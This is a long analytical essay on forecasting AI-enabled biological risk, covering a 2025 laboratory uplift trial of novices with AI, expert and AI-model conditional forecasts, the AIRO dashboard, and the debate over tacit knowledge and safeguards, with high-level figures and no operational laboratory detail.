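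The published conditions, however, concern a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Finding no benefit then would be more reassuring about 2028 than finding none in 2025, so a stated figure for the repeat is only an approximate standard for judging how people reacted to the original. A strict check requires first-round answers about the 2025 trial itself.

### Evidence or conformity

In the first round, the middle half of the panel's outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the resurvey, and Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial's result and the other forecasts together led to greater consensus. But three features of the data suggest that the result didn't cause most of the narrowing.

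Forecasters who agreed about the trial still disagreed widely about the risk of outbreaks. Among the 15 who predicted the trial best, the middle half of the first-round risk estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range of more than 70-fold. This group already expected roughly what happened, so if the other forecasters had learned only what this group had guessed, they would probably have remained about as divided as this group was.

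The panel's conditional forecasts suggest the same thing. The median risk estimate is only about four times higher if the success rate is 50% than if it is 5%, and that difference in success rates is far bigger than the one between what most people predicted and what happened. A trial result with so little influence can't change a 200-fold disagreement much, unless the people at the extremes gave it far more weight than the median respondent did.

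The accurate forecasters also lowered their risk estimates as often as everyone else. Six of the 15 did so, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. The less accurate forecasters had more to learn from the result, so if surprise drove the changes, a larger share of them should have lowered their estimates. There is no sign of that in these figures, though with only 15 people in the accurate group, a real difference could easily be missed, and even they may have been somewhat surprised.

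Some of the nine who raised their estimates may have done so because they saw the other forecasts rather than because of the trial. A forecaster at 0.001% who learns that the median is 0.3% may well move up, whatever the trial found. Moving towards the group can be reasonable, because seventy-six other opinions are evidence, especially if some come from people who know more. But this kind of agreement adds no information about AI or biology, and if the whole panel shares an error, people will converge on it.

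The range could also have narrowed because twelve people dropped out. If six of them had given the lowest forecasts and six the highest, the middle half would have tightened without anyone changing a forecast. FRI can rule this out by comparing the same 65 people in both rounds. Two other causes are harder to account for. People who give a careless or extreme figure the first time often give a more moderate one the second time, and three months of other AI news came between the surveys. Every respondent received the new information, so nobody can tell how much the range would have narrowed without it.

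A better design would randomly divide the forecasters after the first round and have everyone answer again on the same day.

| | Doesn't see others' forecasts | Sees others' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't learn the result** | Effect of time and answering twice | Adds the effect of the group |
| **Learns the result** | Adds the effect of the evidence | Both together |

The organisers would choose a measure of disagreement beforehand, such as the ratio between the upper and lower quartiles, and calculate it for the same people each time. If the range narrows as much among people who see only the forecasts as among those who see both the forecasts and the result, the trial contributed little to the narrowing. The people who see only the result would also show most clearly whether forecasters update as they said they would, since other people's forecasts would not have influenced them.

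Seventy-seven people would make only about 19 per group, too few to measure a range reliably. Organisers could combine groups and compare everyone who learned the result with everyone who didn't, but they would probably still need a few hundred forecasters. They would also have to keep the result from half the panel until the second survey closed, so the trial couldn't be published before then.

Without recruiting more people, FRI could also reveal the result and ask for new estimates, then reveal the group's forecasts and ask again. This would show how much of the narrowing came before anyone saw those forecasts, but it would not separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of answering twice.

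Organisers could measure the group's influence more directly by showing each person a random selection of ten real forecasts. Some people would see mostly high figures and others mostly low ones. Chance alone would decide who saw which, so if people's new estimates followed the figures they were shown, the selection must have influenced them. The organisers would not have to invent data or deceive the participants.

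### Forecasts for a repeat

After learning the result, most forecasters lowered their expectations for later trials. Their median prediction for a repeat in 2026 was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, with the middle half of answers between 6% and 7.5%. For 2030, the median was 11%, with the middle half between 8% and 15%.

The forecasters' close agreement about 2026 is surprising, because they had just overestimated the AI group's success rate by a factor of five. In a group of 77 people, each completion adds 1.3 percentage points to the success rate, so only exactly five completions would give a result between 6% and 7.5%. Each forecaster may have been uncertain and still given a central estimate similar to the others'. But those estimates are all very close to the two success rates the forecasters had just read about, which suggests that many of them took the latest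 figure and added a little.

They may have overcorrected. The 2025 trial showed what novices could do with models from that summer, after a four-hour course. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skill will all improve. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, though heavier users of the models were no more successful at growing cells. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial published in November 2026, reports that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

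If the forecasters are right about 2030, a trial of the same size would probably miss the improvement. If the internet group stays at 5% and the AI group reaches 11%, two groups of about 76 would have roughly a 40% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 90% would take nearly 350 people in each group. A trial of the original size would easily detect a jump to 25%. Anyone planning a repeat therefore has to decide whether to detect only a large change, which the original size allows, or to track gradual progress, which requires a much larger trial.

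The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from the release of any particular model, and using the results to check conclusions drawn from benchmarks. It argues that the supply of skilled staff limits such trials more than money does, and that adding another model costs little once the participants are there. Adding hundreds of participants would presumably be expensive.

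Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the study, but no repeat seems to have been published by early December 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues still write that future studies could find larger effects. An eight-week trial can't finish this year unless it has already started. If none has, nobody will be able to score the 7% forecast, and the 0.7% and 1.3% that forecasters tied to a 2026 repeat will never apply. FRI would then have to ask for new conditional forecasts before the next trial, preferably while its designers can still change the sample size.

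## Conditional forecasts made by AI models

To prepare for another laboratory trial, FRI would have to recruit dozens of experts again, ask each for hours of work and hope that they all returned after the result. Twelve of the 77 forecasters on its last panel did not return. A language model can answer the same questions repeatedly, within minutes each time. de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, observes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that convening people to analyse many alternatives is often prohibitively slow and expensive.

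Unlike a person, a model can also stay the same between surveys. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, don't change, and organisers can start each session with no memory of the last. They could ask for a conditional forecast today, give the same model the result next year, and compare the two answers. Other news wouldn't affect the comparison as long as the model couldn't search the web.

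Resurveying people after a trial can check only their forecasts for the result that occurred. A model that finished training before the trial could read a report of success in one session and a report of failure in another, so organisers could check both of its conditional forecasts. They could also show the model the result in some sessions, the panel's forecasts in others, both in others and neither in the rest. The same comparison with human forecasters would take several hundred people. However, these methods test only consistency, and a model could update exactly as it had said it would and still be wrong about the risk both times.

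Some researchers already use a language model in place of experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports that experts need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model. It describes an alternative in which a language model analyses a benchmark task, including the skills it requires and the practical help that an AI with those skills could give, and then estimates probabilities. The researchers checked whether the estimates tracked the difficulty of hacking tasks, whether harder tasks led to larger estimated uplift, whether changing the strength of the attacker or the defence had consistent effects, and how the trends compared with those of human experts. The model's estimates reflected differences in difficulty and were higher for more capable AI. However, these checks mostly test the direction of a change in risk, while experts disagree mainly about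 its size. A model that raised its risk estimate by a tenth and one that raised it tenfold could both pass them.

### Accuracy on ordinary questions

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best language models on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) benchmark of questions about future events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called the gap modest in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The gap had closed by July 2026, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, Cassi AI's, uses several models and searches for up-to-date information. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (one-sided P = 0.41). On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

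FRI warned that its superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they had worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but independent evidence supports another of its objections. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

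*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market prices the forecasters had been shown. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest to beating the price. On a scale where answering 50% to every question earns 50 points, FRI's baseline models, which lack the tools of the leading systems, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have earned about 71. There is no market price for the chance of an epidemic if novices succeed in a laboratory trial, so parity on ForecastBench probably overstates how well models would do on such a question.

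Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more recent comparison of bots with humans. Each season, a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability that the bot team gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

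| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest lead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. On 20 August, AI agents also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, though de Neufville likens such contests to exhibition matches.

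Most of these questions resolve within months, and organisers can score them. A good record on them is a reason to take a model's forecast of a trial's success rate seriously, but it is much weaker support for a forecast of how that result would change the risk of an epidemic. The best AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress, as people have.

### Accuracy on conditional questions

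According to Alexander, FRI tested AI models on conditional questions in about late 2025, and the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. FRI does not appear to have published the test's design or figures, so the size of the gap is unknown. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement. In November 2026 they thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how they compared with an average smart person. FRI is working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

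Organisers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent without waiting for any event. In four separate sessions, they could ask the model for the baseline risk, the probability of a test result, the risk if that result occurs and the risk if it doesn't, then see whether the answers obey the law of total probability. De Neufville notes that AI agents still sometimes apply probability incorrectly. A model that often failed this check would be a poor choice for conditional forecasts, even if it did well on Metaculus.

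### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of risk forecasts made entirely by AI models. According to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general AI ability, with only one model from each family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. AIRO runs weekly. According to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The main figure is the median of the four forecasts.

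The table compares the forecasts from 10 September with the median answers that FRI's human experts gave to similar questions in May and June. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Catastrophe | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
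| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

AIRO also forecasts human-caused epidemics at several levels of severity. An epidemic can reach each level through deaths, illness or economic damage. One level, for example, is reached at 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. An AIRO forecast at that level is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.3% from FRI's biosecurity experts, who considered only deaths, or with the figure from the later panel, which counted economic damage only if it reached $1 trillion.

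AIRO asks AI models to predict the top ECI score six months ahead, and then the risks if AI does better or worse than that. In September, the median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave AI only a 25% chance of beating. This raised the forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If 0.67% is the average risk across the half of possible outcomes with faster AI progress, the average for the slower half must be about 0.27% for the forecasts to be coherent.

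A 42% rise is small compared with the fivefold difference between the biosecurity experts' two medians, but the condition is also much milder, since it specifies only somewhat faster general progress over six months and no particular dangerous ability. Using each model's own 75th percentile as the condition also makes it harder to test whether the models' later estimates match their forecasts. The four thresholds may differ, so the actual score in March may reach one model's threshold and not another's. I think FRI should add conditions that are the same for every model, such as a fixed ECI score or a stated success rate in a laboratory trial.

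AIRO's weekly changes are also hard to attribute to a single finding, because the models read new material for every run. The set of models also changes. If a new model that gave 8% for 2050 replaced Opus 5, which gave 1.5%, the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.75%, even with the other three forecasts unchanged. FRI could avoid this by continuing to run the original four models alongside the current ones.

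### Scoring forecasts in a replayable game

Real events happen only once, so nobody can see how often a harm would have followed a condition. In Freeciv, the strategy game FRI is using to study conditional and causal forecasts, researchers can replay the same saved game as often as they like. Alexander describes only the principle, so the following example of how the scoring could work uses invented numbers.

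Researchers save a game at turn 100 and ask a model three questions: how likely Rome is to win, how likely it is to win if it goes to war by turn 120, and how likely it is to win if the researchers make it go to war. They then replay the game 1,000 times from the save without interfering. Rome goes to war by turn 120 in 400 replays and wins 280 of them, or 70%. It wins 180 of the other 600, or 30%. The correct answer is therefore 46% for the first question and 70% for the second.

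Next they load the save another 1,000 times and force the war each time, and Rome wins only 45% of the games. When they prevent the war, it wins 47%. War therefore makes almost no difference to Rome's chances; in the earlier runs, Rome had mostly chosen to fight when it was already strong. A model that answered 70% to both questions about war was right about the conditional probability but 25 points too high on Rome's chance of winning when war is forced.

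The game can also test forecasts of rare events. In 100,000 replays, an event with a probability of 0.3% would happen about 300 times, which is enough to distinguish 0.3% from 0.4%. Making the same distinction for the yearly risk of an epidemic would take many thousands of years of observation.

Alexander also describes a way to approach causal questions outside the game. Forecasters can add background conditions, such as whether the economy was already weak, and compare cases that differ only in the factor of interest. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for a model. At least one company tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works. A factor that nobody thought to include could also still mislead everyone.

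Freeciv leaves out much of what makes AI risk hard to forecast. Its rules are fixed, and a player cannot invent a technology that the programmers didn't include. The argument for using it is that the difference in accuracy between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in the game and the real world, which is a reasonable starting assumption but needs testing. "Rome goes to war" has a precise meaning in the game, whereas a forecaster given the condition "AI matches a top team of virologists" has to imagine what else that AI can do. Researchers could make the game somewhat more like AI forecasting by using a scout's report as the condition, since a report, like a benchmark score, can be evidence of danger without causing it.

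### Shared errors and leaked results

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers 241 language models gave on 6 November 2026 when asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, their median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

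The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect training data and developers' alignment choices. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.8, averaging all 241 would remove only about a fifth of the variance in a single model's error. AIRO's limit of one model per family does less to make the forecasts independent than it might, because two companies supplied all four models at launch. On Metaculus, the ten most successful outside bot makers among those who answered a survey after the spring season all used recent GPT-5 models.

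Asking a model the same question several times and averaging its answers reduces random variation but not shared error. In Kauk's study, consistent differences between models and settings accounted for 54% of the variation in single answers and 85% of the variation in averages of five. Kauk used only one English prompt, so the study didn't measure how much the answers depend on wording. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Organisers would need to fix the model, its settings and several wordings before seeing a result. Otherwise, they could later choose the combination that suited them.

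Leaked results make it hard to reconstruct what a model would have forecast before a test. A model whose training data included o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, can't reliably forecast as if that score were unknown, even when prompted to ignore it. An older model's training data may predate the result, but older models are usually worse forecasters. Published forecasts can leak too. A model that gives 1.5% for the risk after AI matches top virologists may be repeating FRI's survey, so its agreement with the experts would not be independent support for their figure. The safest course is to record the model's forecasts before a new trial's results are released, along with the prompts and sources used.

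### Whether experts would accept a model's update

An expert can ignore a model's update without breaking a commitment, because the conditional forecast was the model's. Sceptics can also distrust the models on the grounds that they learned their risk estimates from people who write about AI danger, and concerned experts can distrust them on the grounds that developers' training choices may have made them too reassuring.

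The two sides could agree to rely on an AI model only for how much a result should change the odds. If a model they both accepted estimated that a result should triple the odds of an epidemic, each side would triple its own odds. They could no longer argue about how strong the evidence was, but the ratio between their odds would not change.

To make even that binding, they would have to choose the model and prompts together and promise beforehand to use its answer, much as opponents in an adversarial collaboration choose an arbiter. Superforecasters and people who trust their judgement might agree to this if a model had a strong record on conditional questions, since superforecasters are also trusted because of their records. No AI model has a strong public record on such questions yet.

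## What the biorisk dispute was about before and after each result

Most people who argue in public about AI and biological weapons have never given a conditional forecast, so nobody can compare their later views with one. But the dates of their articles show whether an objection came before or after the result it concerns. The table lists the main question in dispute at each stage.

| Period | Main question | What changed it |
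|---|---|---|
| Until April 2025 | Can language models tell people anything useful that they couldn't find online? | Models outscored virologists on the VCT |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | Does a good score on a written test mean that a model can help in a laboratory? | Active Site's trial found no significant benefit for novices |
| Since February 2026 | Why didn't AI help, and would newer models? | Still in dispute |

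Changing the question in dispute is easier to defend if someone had raised the new question before the result, if the change leads to a prediction that others can test, and if it leaves less to argue about.

### Whether models knew enough to help

At the end of 2024 the published evidence mostly favoured the sceptics. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin of Cohere For AI and 12 co-authors, reviewed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. In the earliest, students with no scientific training used chatbots, and the researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND included one in a study of 45 people, and plans made with a language model did not score significantly higher than plans made without one. OpenAI found no significant difference in a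 study of 100 people, half of them with biology doctorates. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but published few details.

The review concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet alone. This finding was less reassuring than it sounded, because studies of this size can easily miss a modest effect.

Peppin's team also argued that information, however much a model can provide, is usually only an early step, and that an attacker also needs training, equipment and a laboratory. The team knew of no study that connected information from a language model to those later steps, and recommended that researchers examine the whole chain of steps.

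When o3 outscored the virologists four months later, sceptics lost one of their two arguments. Those who then pointed to laboratory skill were repeating the other, which was already on record. The review does not indicate how much each argument had reassured its authors. Someone who had relied equally on both should have become noticeably more worried in April 2025, but someone who had relied only on laboratory skill had little reason to. A pair of conditional forecasts in December 2024 would have shown which kind of sceptic each author was.

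### Whether a written test shows anything about laboratory work

Companies used to be able to use biology tests to help rule out danger, because models did worse than experts on them. Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the paper on Active Site's trial, points out in the post for METR that this stopped working once models overtook experts on most of the tests.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) illustrates the sceptical position with a geography question. Many people who can't name the capital of Laos could pick it from a list of four cities. Similarly, a model that finds errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. Batalis thinks people should be careful about what they conclude from such tests, but does not think this limitation makes the tests bad.

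Before the VCT existed, critics had raised a narrower objection, that a layperson wouldn't know what to ask. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could get good answers from the models. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computing task each, with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

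Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times as high. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT, novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, while experts without AI scored 0.222.

So novices can get expert-level answers from a model, at least when someone gives them a well-written question. In a laboratory they would have to notice the problem and describe it themselves, which the study did not test.

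Some of the other results are less alarming. On a long virology task, novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. The researchers suspect this was because they had given participants the key scientific paper, and they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 0.492 alone, while novices using them scored 0.253. Novices were also overconfident. Those with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely sure. Most of the written-test results came from just ten people, so a few unusually skilled users could have made a large difference.

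Zhang and colleagues call the transfer to physical laboratories an urgent open question. The same month, Hong and colleagues reported that AI had not significantly raised novices' success in Active Site's trial. The trial could have contradicted people who had predicted that success on written tests would not carry over to the laboratory, but its result favored them. It was too small to rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances of success, but its result still contrasts strikingly with that of the computer-based study.

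Anthropic also said in advance what a laboratory study could show, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It described a 2024 pilot with eight people that found no sign that AI helped, though everyone, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might matter less than many people thought. It was co-sponsoring a larger study, apparently Active Site's, and expected the control group to show how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back.

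The control group then did badly, so by the standard Anthropic had set, the hint from the pilot should now count for much less, though the pilot's tasks were also easier. But that standard was flawed, because a completion rate doesn't distinguish novices who failed through lack of practical skill from those whose plan was wrong from the start.

The dispute had moved on, but the earlier question was still open. In September 2026, *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity*, a Portside article by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, still listed as unanswered how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time.

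### Why AI had not helped

Some people thought the trial confirmed that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. Righetti suggested that many participants had been slow to learn how to use them. In *Bio hazards* (2026), a magazine article from May, the trial's senior author Joe Torres said that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argued more broadly in the same article that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

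In November, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND checked the explanation about wrong advice against the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They examined a planning step that participants in the DNA task could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 succeeded in the laboratory. It looked as if the other 44 had known what to do but lacked the practical skill to do it.

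The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

| AI group, DNA task | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a plan that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. The transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation. It may still explain many of the failures, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed. The 41% success rate in that group probably overestimates how well the others would have done with a workable plan, because people who plan carefully may also be more careful in the laboratory.

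By a rough calculation, correcting the planning errors could have doubled the AI group's success rate. If all 60 people had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. If the number finishing all three core tasks had risen in proportion, the group's success rate would have been about 11% instead of 5.2%. The panel surveyed by Parry and colleagues did not expect 11% until 2030. The calculation assumes perfect advice and equal practical skill, so it is close to an upper limit for the effect of fixing this one step.

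These counts cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether the models' advice was worse than what other participants found online. SecureBio created the VCT, so it has some interest in an explanation that keeps written tests relevant. But when the researchers tested 2026 models on the same points, the newer models no longer made several of the mistakes. They also handled poorly written questions much better, which matters because novices often write them.

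The explanation about wrong advice came after the trial, so at first it deserved less credence than one recorded beforehand. It has since gained some credibility because the researchers tested it on evidence that the original analysis had not used. It also makes a new prediction, that many more novices will start laboratory work with a workable plan if they use 2026 models, so it is not merely ad hoc. If that happens but no more of them succeed, wrong advice was not the main obstacle. *Bio hazards* reported that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

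### What people mean by tacit knowledge

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues, also at SecureBio, argued that people rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a protection. They distinguish three kinds: expert judgement that someone could write down but usually doesn't, physical skill that is hard to put into words, and knowledge shared among team members. The VCT can directly test only the first, because its answers are in writing. Some of the confusion comes from not separating these kinds. The Belfer Center describes language models as able to substitute for knowledge that used to be tacit, while sceptics reply that no text can replace practice, and they can both be right if they mean different kinds of knowledge.

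Jia and colleagues also sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. People can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks alone, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that critics treat these skills as one barrier, although the simplest routes to harm require only the basic ones. As evidence that basic skills are common, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that US universities awarded in 2022 and the roughly 7,500 students a year who enter an international competition in engineering biological systems.

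Most of those students had teachers, so their results are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret. The trial is better evidence because its participants had no instruction. Most managed the warm-up task and grew cells, but few completed either of the harder core tasks. This supports the claim that people learn basic skills quickly, but it doesn't show that basic skills are enough to cause serious harm, which is what critics dispute.

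Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the strongest case for the other side in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, arguing that no single person has all the tacit knowledge involved. Some belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it, some belongs to teams and tends to disappear when they split up, and some is part of how an organisation works. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a site in Kazakhstan, the staff there had extensive instructions and samples. They still took five years, and succeeded only after scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. On this view, even error-free advice from an AI would not be enough, and a novice couldn't recognise errors if there were any. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that most assessments stop at the first stage of development, when there is an agent but not yet a weapon.

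The Soviet case is good evidence about large weapons programmes but weaker evidence about individuals, who would attempt something much smaller. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives another example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had about $1 billion and a team of specialists but harmed nobody with its anthrax attack. A reader replied that the cult was unusually incompetent. On the opposite side, Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive, though his work involved no biology. Each case shows that an outcome is possible without showing how often it would happen.

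The clearest sign in the trial that AI helped was in growing cells, not in the DNA task, which was partly done on a computer. One would expect the opposite if AI were good with written information but poor at teaching practical skill. Active Site concludes that the models may have helped modestly with tasks involving tacit knowledge. The evidence is weak, but it counts against the claim that AI cannot help with practical work at all.

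Both sides agree that expert judgement is hard to acquire, and there is now some evidence on how well AI can supply it. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, which may not always have been the best choice.

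Jia and colleagues could accept this result and remain just as worried, because they think an attacker may not need expert judgement. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could reasonably find it reassuring. Better scores on LabBench are therefore unlikely to bring their views closer until they agree on which skills an attacker needs. That question is very hard to study openly. According to *Bio hazards*, building parts of a weapon to demonstrate that AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

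Attention is also moving from novices to people with some training. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told the magazine that people with some training are a particular concern, and Active Site wants to study skilled users of AI. SecureBio had warned before the trial's results that a study of novices might not persuade people mainly worried about this group, so the objection is not an after-the-fact excuse. Another null result with novices would therefore leave a large part of the dispute open.

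### Acting without an answer

In May 2025, Anthropic had to choose safeguards for the release of Claude Opus 4 before anyone had settled these questions. The company had planned stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that could substantially help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could do this, although it had not shown that the model could.

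Some of Anthropic's evidence came from trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical attack. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to plans from people using Claude with its safeguards removed than to plans from people with only the internet. Anthropic had itself raised the main objection to this evidence, which is that such trials are imperfect substitutes for the real world, where an attacker also needs tacit knowledge, materials and persistence.

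The decision depended on whether Anthropic could show that the model was safe enough, so sceptics and concerned experts did not have to agree on how dangerous it was. That rule is sensible if the burden of safeguards is small compared with the harm they might prevent, but it makes safeguards much easier to apply than to remove. Once models outscore experts, a written test can hardly rule out a risk. In its September 2025 article, Anthropic says that the laboratory study would inform its assessment of risk, but names no result that would lead it to relax the safeguards. The trial then found no significant benefit, and nobody could cite a commitment about what should follow.

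Righetti recommends that companies decide separately when to start developing safeguards and when they must have reliable ones in place. Safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a worrying trial result would start too late. Companies should also think beforehand about which results would require safeguards. Publishing which results would make them unnecessary would be useful too, so that people who already think they are unnecessary know what evidence could change the company's mind.

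### Agreeing on the stages beforehand

Righetti's report for the research organisation GovAI, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a way to set in advance the steps from a trial result to a risk estimate. It covers only epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. Its higher estimate applies if a randomised trial finds a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of graduates who could make a virus, and if experts judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

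The model has six inputs. Five determine the yearly risk, and the sixth is the number of deaths if an epidemic occurs. The table shows Righetti's central estimates, with arrows for those that would change if AI met the condition.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the resources | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
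| Share of those who would overcome other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try each year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attempt starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Without AI, the first three rows give about 20,000 biology PhDs who could succeed, and applying the fourth gives about 0.006 attempts a year. Adding the other groups brings the total to about 0.008 attempts a year. One in five attempts starts an epidemic, so the yearly risk is about 0.16%. The same calculation with AI gives about 1.1%. Righetti's published estimates, which come from simulations that allow for uncertainty, are 0.15% and 1.0%.

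The trial in the condition would measure only one of the changes, the rise from 1% to 11% among graduates. That change alone would raise the risk to about 0.5%. The rest of the increase assumes that AI would also help PhDs and the general public, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. Without the assumption about willingness, the estimate would be about 0.7%. Two people who accept the same trial result could still disagree about the risk by a factor of two.

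Righetti deliberately chose reviewers with different published views, and the 11 reviewers gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. Righetti acknowledges that they had read a draft containing his figures, which probably drew their answers closer to his. Even so, some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap. Righetti's own 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%.

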